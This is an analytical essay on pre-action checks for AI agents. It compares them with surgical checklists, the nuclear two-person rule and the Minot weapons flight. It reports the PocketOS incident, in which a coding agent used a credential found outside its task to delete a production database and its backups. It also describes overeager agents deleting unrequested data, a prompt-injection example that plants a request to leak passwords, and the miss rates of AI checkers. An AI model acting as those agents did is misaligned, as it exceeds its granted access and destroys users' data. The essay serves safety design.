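# Checks before action for AI agents: lessons from surgical checklists, two-person rules and read-backs

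## What a check before action is, and what it can catch

A check before action is a step between deciding to do something and doing it, when a person or a mechanism compares what is about to happen with what should happen and can still stop it. Surgical teams, nuclear weapons crews, air traffic controllers and hospital pharmacies have long used such checks, mostly where a mistake is hard to undo. Software makers now build similar checks for AI agents, which are AI models that work on a task by taking actions through software, such as running commands or sending messages.

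An accident at PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations and payments, shows what can happen without a check before action. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) recounts that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the live system for testing. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It needed an access token, a string of characters that lets a program act on an account. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had made the token for adding and removing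 web domains, without knowing that it could also delete live data. With one command, the agent deleted the production database in nine seconds and, as far as Crane could see, the backups on the same volume.

Nothing checked that command between the agent writing it and Railway carrying it out. Railway had a suitable safeguard, but only in its web dashboard. Writing for the company, Abdelwahab explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that anyone who deleted a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while deletions through the programming interface, which the agent used, took effect at once. The agent also had written rules, including one against running destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user asked. But a rule in an agent's instructions is not a check on the agent, because the agent's own model has to apply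 it. Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

### The parts of a check

A checker looks at a proposed action, which is one command or tool call that an agent has written but not yet run. At PocketOS, the proposed action was a short request to Railway to delete the volume with a certain ID number.

A person or software can judge a proposed action. A fixed check applies ordinary program rules, with no AI judgement. Railway's delay is one example. Another is the safeguard Crane asked for afterwards, a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as typing the volume's name. A checking agent is a separate AI model call that allows or blocks another agent's proposed action. If it blocks the action, the first agent gets a notice and has to find another way or stop.

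Any checker also needs a reference to compare the action with, such as a sealed code, a patient's consent form or a stated spending limit. At PocketOS, the deletion command identified the volume only by a string of characters beginning 3d2c42fb, so nobody could have told from the command alone whether it pointed at test data or live data. A list of production volumes would have shown which it was. The user's original request would have been nearly as useful a reference, because it included no deletion.

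Checks matter most for irreversible actions, and whether an action is irreversible depends on the circumstances as well as the action itself. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring things exactly. A full record of the earlier state must exist, whoever is responsible must already be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. An action that fails any of these conditions is strictly irreversible, although money or extra work can sometimes make up for it. By this test, the PocketOS deletion was irreversible for Crane even though the data came back. Railway held copies that Crane could not reach, and by Saturday morning rental firms had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars.

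Restoring a saved copy can do harm. In Waghmare and Sufi's file experiments, it wiped out later edits by someone else. Judgements about reversibility also vary a lot. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 software tools into five classes, ranging from tools that only read to tools that do things like send content to outsiders, which no backup can recall. When Sufi re-rated a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the first sorting, and 67 put the tool in a class whose actions are harder to undo.

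Few agent actions appear to be irreversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that 0.8% of a sample of about a million tool calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The figure is rough because Claude classified the calls and Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data. Still, it helps explain why few people want a check before every action.

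### When the check happens

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and distinguishes checks on a whole plan before any of it runs, checks on each action just before it runs, and checks on the record afterwards.

Checking the whole plan lets someone reject it before anything happens. But this requires a complete plan, and agents often choose each step based on the result of the last. The PocketOS deletion probably never appeared in a plan, because the agent chose it after hitting the mismatch. A person who had approved a plan for routine staging work would have had no reason to object. People seem to examine plans more carefully than single steps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, reject 39% of the plans it presents and 3% of its requests for permission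 to take a single action. Approval fatigue, the loss of attention that follows many harmless requests, probably explains part of the gap, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with.

A check on each action can handle steps that nobody foresaw, and it is the kind of check that could have stopped this deletion. But it doesn't account for later steps, so it can miss a series of steps that each look harmless but do damage together. A blocked agent may also try another route. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe ways to proceed. This is a single study, and Dantas and colleagues want it replicated before anyone relies on it.

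A check that runs after an action can't prevent that action. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for agent software, includes an auditor that runs after each action and before the next, so it can prevent only the next one. This is useful when harm builds up over many steps, but does very little when one command does all the damage. A delay such as Railway's can let a later check prevent the damage even then. If a deletion stays pending for 48 hours, a person who notices the missing data the next morning still has time to stop it.

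### Why an action can be wrong

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action.

One is overeagerness, where the agent has the user's goal right but goes further than the user would approve. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code project. The agent started deleting branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the local ones. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on requests like this. One request was to tidy a folder holding two junk files, two project files and an old backup with the only copy of the live system's passwords. Three of the four coding agents tested deleted the backup. Claude Code overstepped in none of the paired scenarios when the request spelled out what the user consented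 to, but in 17.1% of them when Qu and colleagues removed only that passage.

An honest mistake comes from a wrong belief, such as when the agent takes a shared resource for a test one, or someone else's branch for its own. A possible example is the coding agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, which Fadilpašić (2026) reported in September in *'I broke something'*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* traces the loss to junctions, which are folder entries that lead to a different folder elsewhere on the disk, so a deletion aimed at one folder can reach another.

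In a prompt injection, an outsider tries to divert the agent from the user's task by planting instructions in material it reads. For example, a file might tell the agent to post the project's passwords to a web address "for validation". The remaining reason is a misaligned model that pursues a goal of its own. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice, though it tested every model for it.

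A real case can fit more than one category. The PocketOS agent used a token it happened to find and deleted something nobody had asked it to delete, which is overeagerness. But when Crane asked for an explanation, the agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, which would be an honest mistake. A model's later account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it, but the guess is at least plausible because, by Aquino's account, the volume had the same name in staging and in production.

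The older practices were developed to deal with different errors. A surgical checklist is mainly meant to catch omissions, such as an antibiotic that nobody gave. The two-person rule for nuclear weapons is meant to stop anyone with bad intent from acting alone. When a pilot reads a clearance back, the controller can catch anything the pilot misheard. A second signature on a drug dose or a payment mainly guards against slips, such as a misplaced decimal point, though banks also use it to guard against fraud.

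Some of these jobs carry over to agents fairly directly. Human slips resemble an agent's honest mistakes, and the lone wrongdoer resembles a misaligned model or an agent following an attacker's planted instructions. Miscommunication resembles an agent misreading a vague request, but a check on single actions doesn't include a step where the agent repeats the request in its own words and the user confirms it.

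Checks before action are worst suited to catching omissions, because a checking agent sees only the actions that another agent proposes. If an agent forgets to back up a database before changing it, there is no proposed backup to check. The checker can catch the omission only if, when the agent proposes the change, it asks whether a backup exists. None of the older practices was designed quite for overeagerness, where the agent heard the request correctly, made no slip and has no bad intent. Anthropic calls overeager actions tricky to catch because they look like reasonable problem-solving.

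### Counting a checker's errors

A checker's miss rate is the share of wrong or unauthorized actions it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of acceptable actions it stops. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use the same two measures in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 20 of them wrong, and the checker misses 10% of the wrong actions and blocks 5% of the correct ones.

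| | Let through | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Good actions | 931 | 49 | 980 |
| All actions | 933 | 67 | 1,000 |

The checker stops nine wrong actions in ten, which sounds good. Yet of its 67 blocks only 18, or about 27%, are justified. Good actions outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate on the good ones yields more blocks than a high success rate on the wrong ones. In general, if w is the share of actions that are wrong, m the miss rate and f the false-block rate, the share of blocks that are justified is

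w(1 − m) / [w(1 − m) + (1 − w)f].

If 2 actions per thousand were wrong instead of 20, only about 3.5% of the same checker's blocks would be correct. As the agent makes fewer mistakes, a larger share of the blocks are false alarms, and the user becomes more tempted to switch the checker off.

Neither rate means much without the other, since a checker that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero. When Yang and colleagues put a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, into Claude Code's checker, its misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24 out-of-scope actions. This happened because the model refused to answer every request that reached the checker's more careful stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

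A checker's miss rate also depends on which wrong actions it is tested on, and the rate that matters is the one for errors the agent really makes. Anthropic reported that Claude Code's checker missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle data out, but 17% of 52 overeager actions from Anthropic employees' real sessions. With so few real cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a miss rate of 11% for clearly dangerous commands that researchers had planted and 7% for another collection of synthetic attacks, and warned against taking the 7% as the rate on real traffic.

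Planted errors tend to be conspicuous, and they are unlikely to include mistakes that the checker shares with the agent because both hold the same false belief. Yang and colleagues planted no errors in their main test. They gave three coding agents ordinary operations tasks, collected the out-of-scope actions the agents took, and looked at how each product's own checker had handled them. The checkers had approved between 54% and 93% of these actions. Claude Code's checker had the lowest miss rate, with 13 misses out of 24. Most of the actions broke limits that the user's request never mentioned, so much of the problem came from vague requests, but users do write vague requests. If the 20 wrong actions in the example were like the synthetic data thefts, about one would get through. If they were like the overeager actions of Anthropic's employees, three or four would. At the 54% miss rate that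 Yang and colleagues measured for Claude Code, about eleven would.

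## The surgical safety checklist

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a 19-item checklist for surgical teams in 2008, and it has become one of the most studied checks before action. Measuring how often it misses errors would require planting them in real operations, so researchers have mostly counted deaths and complications instead. Their results range from nearly half of deaths prevented to no detectable benefit. Much of the debate over why the results differ is about whether teams perform the check or only record that they did.

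### Three pauses

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) describes a checklist that has the team stop at three points in an operation and go through a few items aloud each time.

"Sign in" comes before anaesthesia, while the patient can usually still answer questions. At least a nurse and an anaesthesia professional take part. "Time out" comes just before the first incision and involves everyone in the room. "Sign out" comes before the patient leaves the operating room. A nurse goes through the items aloud, and then the surgeon, the nurse and the anaesthesia professional discuss what the patient will need during recovery.

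| Pause | Items with a reference to compare | Items about readiness | Items that only make the team talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign in | Patient confirms identity, site, procedure and consent; mark on the skin | Working pulse oximeter; known allergies; airway risks; fluids in case of heavy bleeding | None |
| Time out | Identity, site and procedure again; scans of the right patient; antibiotics within the past 60 minutes | Sterility and equipment | Introductions by name and role; difficulties that the surgeon, anaesthesia staff and nurses expect |
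| Sign out | Counts of needles, sponges and instruments; patient's name on the specimen label | Equipment problems to fix | Concerns about recovery |

The items with a reference work like the checks in the PocketOS example. If the surgeon is about to open the left knee and the mark is on the right one, anybody in the room can see the conflict, but only if they look. The WHO wording lets a team confirm the patient, site and procedure from memory. A later, stricter version in *Appendix I. Checklist Observation Tool and FAQs*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), has the team confirm that the procedure matches the consent form.

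The items that prompt discussion have no right answer to check against. A surgeon who warns of an unusual step gives the anaesthetist and nurses time to prepare. Introductions are even less like an error check. If introductions help, it is because people work together better and speak up sooner once they know each other's names.

Sign out mostly happens after the action it checks. It can't stop a surgeon from leaving a sponge in the patient, but the team can still remove the sponge before the patient leaves the room.

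Checklists work best against slips, such as forgetting a familiar step when tired or distracted. Reading an item aloud can remind the team of a step that everyone forgot. PSNet's *Checklists* (2019), a primer for hospital staff, attributes most errors in health care to slips and says checklists are probably not the right remedy for errors of judgement, such as a wrong diagnosis.

### Two ways of using a list

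Checklist designers distinguish between "read-do" and "do-confirm" lists. With a read-do list, someone reads an item and someone carries it out before they go on to the next. This suits rare or unfamiliar procedures, where people can't rely on habit and the order may matter. It is slow, but a program can enforce it by withholding the next step, which is one attraction of building checklists into agent software.

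With a do-confirm list, people work from memory and then stop to confirm that they have done everything. The WHO list is mostly of this kind. By the time out, for example, somebody should already have given the antibiotics, and the team only confirms this. Introductions are an exception, since people usually make them when they reach that item.

Do-confirm interferes less with skilled work, but it shares a weakness with nurses' double checks of drug doses, which is that everyone expects the answer to be yes. A nurse who asks "antibiotics given?" may get a yes from someone who remembers giving them to the previous patient. Looking at the drug chart would prevent this, but it takes longer than answering from memory, and nobody else can tell from the answer whether the person looked. A team can also recite the list from memory and leave out an item, so AHRQ has observers note whether teams do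 that.

### What the main studies found

Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist between October 2007 and September 2008 in eight hospitals, including ones in Seattle, London and the Tanzanian town of Ifakara. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards, all aged 16 or older and having surgery other than heart surgery. The rates of death and complications both fell by more than a third.

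Governments and hospitals adopted the list quickly after that. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) used this as a natural experiment. It compared operations at 101 hospitals in a three-month period before each hospital adopted a checklist with those in a three-month period starting three months after adoption. Across more than 215,000 operations, it found no significant change in deaths or complications.

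*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports a randomized trial in two Norwegian hospitals. The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which all groups start without the checklist and adopt it one after another in random order. The groups were five surgical specialties, three at one hospital and two at the other. At most points in the rollout, some specialties used the checklist and others didn't, which helps to separate its effect from changes over time. Complications fell sharply, but the fall in deaths was not statistically significant.

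Hospitals in South Carolina could join a programme that offered coaching, team training and support from other hospitals. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017) compares the 14 hospitals that completed it with 44 that did not. Death rates in the two groups followed similar trends before the programme and diverged afterwards.

| Study | Comparison | Deaths | Complications |
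|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | 8 hospitals, before and after | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues | 101 hospitals, before and after | 0.71% to 0.65%, not significant | 3.86% to 3.82%, not significant |
| Haugen and colleagues | 5 specialties, random order | 1.6% to 1.0%, not significant | 19.9% to 12.4% |
| *Mortality Trends* | 14 hospitals that completed the programme | 3.38% to 2.84% | Deaths only |
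| *Mortality Trends* | 44 other hospitals | 3.50% to 3.71%, not significant | Deaths only |

The rates in different rows aren't comparable, because the patients differ. About three-fifths of the Ontario operations were day surgery, while the South Carolina figures cover only inpatients.

The Norwegian trial has the strongest design of the four, but the usually cited fall in complications, from 19.9% to 11.5%, counts only the 2,263 operations where the team completed all three parts of the list. The table gives the figure for all 3,083 operations after the list was introduced, which is the fairer comparison. By subtraction, complications followed about 15% of the 820 operations with an incomplete list or none. That is still well below the original 19.9%, so either a partly completed list helps or something besides the list changed.

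The mix of patients did change. Orthopaedic operations made up 33% of the cases without the checklist and 55% of the cases with it, and orthopaedic patients had far fewer complications than heart and chest patients. After Haugen and colleagues adjusted for this, for how ill the patients were and for the date, the odds of a complication were still nearly twice as high without the checklist. But they left the 820 operations out of that calculation. I expect that the checklist did reduce complications in these hospitals, but by less than the headline figure.

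More recent reviews haven't settled the matter. In 2024, *Safety of surgery* assessed meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, and found that they consistently report lower rates of death and complications with the checklist. But it rated confidence in their results "critically low" on AMSTAR 2, a standard tool for judging reviews. Their agreement adds little evidence if most of them rely on the same kinds of weak study.

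### Why the results conflict

Critics have doubted the checklist's early results partly because they were so large. In a 2019 debate, *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, Urbach and another surgeon, Justin Dimick, pointed out that modern hospitals already required most of the checklist's steps, and that nobody had shown any of them to reduce surgical deaths by itself. It would therefore be surprising if saying the steps aloud halved the death rate.

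In a before-and-after study, it is easy to mistake the effect of another change for the effect of a checklist. Surgery gets safer over time anyway, and people may work more carefully when they know that researchers are counting their complications. Haynes and colleagues found that the fall in complications was just as clear when no observer was in the room, but the teams knew about the study either way.

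At one of the eight hospitals, teams completed all six of the safety steps that Haynes and colleagues measured for 94.1% of patients before the checklist was introduced and 94.2% afterwards. Complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Perhaps the introductions and briefings helped, though nobody could measure how well teams did them, or perhaps the improvement had little to do with the checklist.

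The cause is much easier to see at another hospital, where teams went from giving antibiotics properly in 30% of cases to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. To use the checklist, three of the eight hospitals had to start giving antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the ward. This benefit is real, but a hospital that already gives antibiotics on time can't gain it.

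But Urbach and colleagues also used a before-and-after design, so weak design can't be the whole explanation. If surgery was getting safer anyway, the Ontario checklists should have looked more effective than they were.

Another bias affects studies that look only at completed checklists. Urbach and colleagues discuss a Dutch hospital where the odds of death fell by 77% among patients whose teams completed the list, but did not fall among the others. In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), a reply to their critics, they argue that teams tend to skip the list in emergencies, when patients are most likely to die. Patients with completed lists would then have done better even if the list had no effect. An audit of a neurosurgical centre in Nepal, *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, found that staff had not filled in the list for 38%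 of emergency operations, which is consistent with this argument. The objection also applies to the Norwegian headline figure, but not to the eight-hospital study, which enrolled consecutive patients whether or not the team had done the list properly.

Atul Gawande, a surgeon whose research team helped the WHO develop the checklist, wrote its best-known defence, *When checklists work and when they don't*. He argued that the Ontario study was too small to detect a moderate benefit, was done too soon, and measured the effect of a government mandate without establishing whether teams used the list. He compared it to a drug trial in which nobody knows whether the patients took the drug.

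Gawande is partly right about the Ontario study's size. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death ran from 20% lower to 3% higher. This rules out anything like the halving in the eight-hospital study, at least for checklists as Ontario hospitals used them, but it doesn't rule out the 18% reduction he cites from a US Veterans Administration programme with a day of team training. He also complains that many of the patients, such as those having eye surgery, were very unlikely to die. This matters less than it seems to, because inpatients accounted for nearly all the deaths, and their death rate fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, which was not significant either.

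The complaint about timing is weaker. Urbach and colleagues repeated the analysis with longer and shorter intervals and got similar results.

Hospitals that started using the checklist before April 2010 saw no more benefit than those that started later, which suggests that hospitals' reluctance to adopt it doesn't explain the Ontario result. However, some of the early hospitals may have been anticipating the reporting rule.

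Making the checklist mandatory doesn't seem to be the problem either. Scotland also did so, but it spent several years on the change, with a local champion in every hospital and continuing monitoring. In the 2019 debate, Haynes and Gawande reported that surgical deaths there fell by 39%, with no such fall among patients who did not have operations. The checklist was one part of a larger safety programme, so the whole fall can't be attributed to it. English hospitals, which had a mandate but little support, reported nearly universal use, but according to Gawande, observers found teams following the critical elements in just 9% of cases.

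Ontario was probably closer to England than to Scotland. Hospitals reported using the list in at least 98% of operations from the summer of 2010 on, but they supplied those figures themselves. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes an editorial by the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape, who thought it likely that the list "was not actually used". Leape noted that about 90% of the hospitals that shared their checklist had used a standard version unchanged, and took this as a sign that the teams had never worked on it together. However, 97 of the 101 hospitals told Urbach and colleagues that they had run an educational programme or made a special effort to introduce the list.

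I think the critics and the defenders are both partly right. Nobody knows how well Ontario's teams performed the checklist, so the study provides little evidence about what a well-performed one can do. But it is good evidence about the results of requiring hospitals to report that they use one. A government can require such reports much more easily than it can make surgical teams pay attention to the checks.

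It is also risky to blame every disappointing result on poor use. Urbach and colleagues complained in their reply that few of their critics considered that the list might not work very well. Teams often missed steps even where the list seemed to succeed. In the eight-hospital study, teams with the list carried out all six measured steps for only 57% of patients. At the hospital where wound infections fell dramatically, they never carried out all six for any patient.

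The South Carolina result is open to the same doubt. Urbach and Dimick note that deaths didn't fall statewide, and that hospitals that finish a demanding voluntary programme differ from those that don't. Haynes and Gawande largely accept this. They agree that the teams most able to improve are the most likely to use a checklist well, but argue that those teams still need a tool. Deaths fell by about 16% in the hospitals that completed the programme, and a small rise elsewhere accounts for the rest of the reported 22% difference.

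I think a well-supported checklist probably prevents some complications, especially where teams had been missing basic steps. The effect on deaths is less certain, and in a typical modern hospital any reduction is almost certainly less than half.

### Boxes ticked and items done

When the South Carolina results came out, Medical Xpress (2017) quoted Gawande as warning that checklists won't reduce deaths if teams treat them as "just ticking a box". Several researchers have watched operations to find out how often teams do this.

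*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared video of 45 gynaecological operations at a Copenhagen hospital in 2021 with the patients' electronic records, where a nurse ticks off each checklist item. Teams had completed 89% of the items according to the records, but 47% according to the video.

| | Items completed, by the records | Items completed, on video |
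|---|---|---|
| Sign in | 80% | 40% |
| Time out | 95% | 47% |
| Sign out | 92% | 57% |

When scoring the videos, Møller and colleagues counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time, so a nurse who silently checked the patient's allergies got no credit. Some of the gap therefore comes from checks that staff did silently. But the checklist is meant to be spoken, because the rest of the team learns nothing from a silent check. The staff had also agreed to be filmed, so their usual performance may have been worse.

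All 45 teams did some kind of sign in and time out, and 36 did a sign out. A hospital that counted only whether each pause took place would have recorded almost perfect use. But the typical time out lasted about 40 seconds, with eight items to cover. On average, about a quarter of the people in the room carried on with something else during the pauses, such as opening instruments or using a phone. When a new person joined the team partway through an operation, nobody repeated the introductions or anything else.

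This was one operating room, but the pattern is common. *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* reviews 13 studies of how fully teams use the list. Teams started it in more than 90% of operations, but how much they completed varied widely, and they did worst at sign out. In *Implementing a surgical checklist*, Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012) found that staff at a children's hospital often left out individual items. They attributed this to the way the hospital had introduced the list.

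These studies are snapshots, so they can't show whether teams started well and became careless or never did the whole list. But there are clear reasons why more items are ticked than checked. The Copenhagen nurse has to fill in the form whatever the team does, and several people are busy preparing at once during sign in. Leape wrote that if a hospital requires a checklist, the person responsible for the paperwork will make sure every box is ticked. Public reporting also gives managers a reason not to look too closely.

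### What hospitals have done about it

Instead of relying on ticked boxes, researchers can watch how teams use the checklist. Colorado hospitals said that using it was standard practice, but a statewide survey suggested otherwise, so Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues had trained staff observe 854 operations in ten hospitals (*Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, 2015). For *Reality check of using the surgical safety checklist* (2018), Sendlhofer, Lumenta and colleagues sent independent observers into operating theatres at a university hospital in Graz, Austria, to rate how well teams followed the list. After each day of observation, they wrote a report with possible improvements.

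Ideally, AHRQ's observation form is filled in by someone outside the team. Besides the checklist items, it covers whether everyone came to a "hard stop", whether each person said something and whether the surgeon was still in the room for the final discussion. It would be hard for a team to score well on these questions just by filling in boxes. But observers are expensive, and teams may behave better while someone is watching.

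Other hospitals have tried to make the list easier to perform. Jain and colleagues made particular people responsible for particular items, chose team leaders to promote the list, gave staff a memory aid and revised the list using feedback from the people who used it. Teams completed 27% of items across 45 operations before these changes and 77% across 59 operations afterwards. The increase is large, but this is another before-and-after result, and it is unclear which changes mattered because several were made at once.

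Giving someone responsibility for each pause seems sensible to me. In Copenhagen, sign in scored lowest on the video, and no one role was clearly in charge of it. A theatre nurse started it in about half of the operations, a nurse anaesthetist in a third, and a doctor in the rest. But sign in also had the most items and came at the busiest part of the preparation, so a lack of leadership is only one possible cause of the low score.

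Local redesign is less clearly helpful. Leape saw an unmodified list as a warning sign, and people may take more care over a list they helped to write. But the Copenhagen department had adapted the WHO list to its own needs, lengthening it from 19 items to 28, and its teams then said fewer than half of the items aloud. Moving the list to a computer doesn't solve the problem either. PSNet reports that staff complete electronic checklists more often than paper ones, but the Copenhagen list was electronic too, and its records overstated what the teams had done by 42 percentage points.

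## The two-person rule for nuclear weapons, and the flight from Minot in 2007

Surgical teams use checklists mainly because people forget things. The US Air Force forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon because one person might misuse it, on purpose or through incompetence. As far as outsiders can tell, the rule works well against that danger. But it did not stop crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota from loading six nuclear-armed missiles onto a bomber in August 2007. The crews believed the missiles carried only dead weight. Four groups should have checked the missiles before takeoff, and none of them did it properly.

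### Nobody alone with a weapon

The U.S. Air Force calls its rule the two-person concept. The current version, in *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), aims to "minimize and detect opportunities" for a lone individual to do something incorrect or unauthorized to a nuclear weapon, a weapon system or a critical component. Its predecessor, *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), aimed to make sure that a lone individual "cannot" do so. The newer wording is less ambitious and probably more accurate, since someone quick enough can do damage while a colleague is watching.

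The rule applies in no-lone zones, where at least two authorized people must be present during any task. The Air Force marks these zones at entry points inside a site but forbids signs on the outside, because they would show strangers which buildings and aircraft require two people.

Under the two-person rule, each member of a team must hold a certificate of personal reliability, have finished training in nuclear safety and security, know the requirements of the particular task, and have orders to perform it. Each must also be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". A trustworthy guard who couldn't tell a correct step from a wrong one would not count. Crews must carry out the critical procedures exactly as written, so anyone who knows a procedure can see a departure from it without having to judge whether the departure is a good idea.

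A team member who sees a wrong act must immediately try to stop it and then report it, even if the person doing it is more senior.

The U.S. Air Force also requires people to report a violation whenever a lone individual has had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, whether or not anything happened. Losing sight of someone for a moment isn't a violation if that person couldn't have done any harm. For example, a team member may use a lavatory inside the zone as long as it gives no access to the weapon. Reporting opportunities lets commanders act long before anyone misuses a weapon.

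The two-person rule restricts who can be on a team. At least one member must have passed the full certification process, so two people with interim certification can't work together. The person who controls entry to a zone can't team up with someone inside it. Otherwise a person could be alone with the weapon while the only witness stood at the door, and a dishonest gatekeeper could let in an accomplice and then vouch for them. People cleared for "Sigma 14" information, which concerns ways of setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization, can't join a team that has access to a weapon.

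Locks can sometimes replace the second person. During certain maintenance work at a missile launch centre, one qualified person may watch a door alone, but only if the critical components have been removed from the centre, the entrance has two combination locks, and nobody knows both combinations.

These measures guard against one person acting alone. To stop two people acting together, the Air Force relies mostly on screening. If one certified person in a thousand were willing to misuse a weapon, both members of a random pair would be willing about once in a million pairings. That figure is far too low if wrongdoers can recruit each other or choose their partners. The calculation also doesn't apply to honest mistakes, because two people who have read the same wrong document will both believe it.

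### What a missile crew checks

The two-person rule is best known from the launch of land-based missiles. Current details are secret, but former launch officers have outlined how it works for the Minuteman missile.

Two officers in an underground control centre receive a launch order as a coded message. Each copies and decodes it without seeing the other's answer, and then they compare results. Because this check is independent, the two versions will differ if one officer mishears a character.

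The two officers then check whether the order is genuine by comparing the code in the message with the code on a sealed card, which other people prepared long before the message existed. The card and the launch keys are in a steel safe with two padlocks. Each officer knows the combination to only one padlock, so neither can read the card or take out the keys alone. Together they open the safe, break the seal and check whether the characters match, which requires no judgement.

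If the codes match, the officers enter an unlock code that came with the order and turn their keys. The two switches are too far apart for one person to reach both, and the officers have to turn their keys at almost the same moment. An immediate launch normally also needs a second crew at another control centre to do the same.

The two-person rule is stronger than a surgical time out, which a hurried surgeon can mumble through, because the equipment enforces much of it. One tired officer can't turn both keys. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that crew members once fell asleep when they should have been watching a container of missile codes. The Air Force said that the codes stayed in locked containers whose combinations only the crew knew, that security forces controlled access to the building, and that the codes were out of date anyway. PocketOS had no comparable lock. If the deletion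 had needed another credential, held somewhere the agent couldn't reach, the agent would have had to stop.

A matching code shows only that the sender had the right code, not that they had the right to use it or a good reason to. If a thief or an impostor sent a properly formed order with a valid code, both officers would see the same match, and so would the crew at the other centre. Railway similarly accepted the PocketOS agent's command because the token was valid.

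The procedure also does not protect against a valid order that is a terrible idea. The Air Force's safety standards call for measures to prevent deliberate launch, "except upon execution of emergency war orders or when directed by competent authority". Once a crew has confirmed that an order is authentic, it has nothing left to check. This is deliberate, because a crew that could stop a launch it disagreed with would guard against a reckless president but would also make the threat of retaliation less credible.

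There has been no known unauthorized launch of a US nuclear missile. That is encouraging, but we can't calculate the rule's miss rate from it, because nobody knows how many people would have tried to launch one if the rule hadn't existed.

### Six warheads on the wrong pylon

In 2007 the Air Force was moving cruise missiles from Minot to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. Technicians at Minot took out the nuclear warheads, and B-52 bombers then carried the missiles south, six on a pylon under each wing. From the outside, a missile with a warhead looks the same as one with an inert payload. To tell them apart, someone has to shine a flashlight through a small diamond-shaped window and read the label inside.

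Two investigations explain how live warheads ended up on one of these flights. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, wrote *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008). Major General Douglas Raaberg wrote the Air Force's own account, *Commander Directed Report of Investigation*, with testimony from more than 70 witnesses. The Air Force released it to outsiders only after a freedom of information request, and blacked out parts of it. Jane Vaynman described the two-year wait for the request in Arms Control Wonk's *Minot AFB Investigation, meet FOIA*.

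The trouble began when staff at Minot decided to replace one of the two pylons due to fly with another whose parts were closer to their expiry dates. They updated the movement plan but not the internal documents that crews used every day. Technicians therefore removed the warheads from the replacement pylon, while the daily documents still listed the original, which had all six of its warheads.

According to Raaberg, everyone in the munitions squadron ignored the signed weekly schedule and worked from informal slides prepared by a very junior airman. Supervisors then used the slides to draw up the next week's schedule, which listed the old pylon. The wing commander approved that schedule, so by 29 August the crews had official instructions to move the wrong pylon.

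The Defense Science Board identified four groups that should have verified the payload between the storage shelter and take-off.

| Group | What it should have done | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout crew, which opens the shelter | Check every missile in the shelter before any other work starts | Did not check properly and missed the warheads |
| Convoy crew, which tows the pylon | Verify the payload, then connect the trailer | Connected the trailer without verifying |
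| Crew chief at the aircraft | Verify the payload before accepting it | Did not verify |
| Aircrew | Check every missile on both pylons | Checked one missile, on the other pylon |

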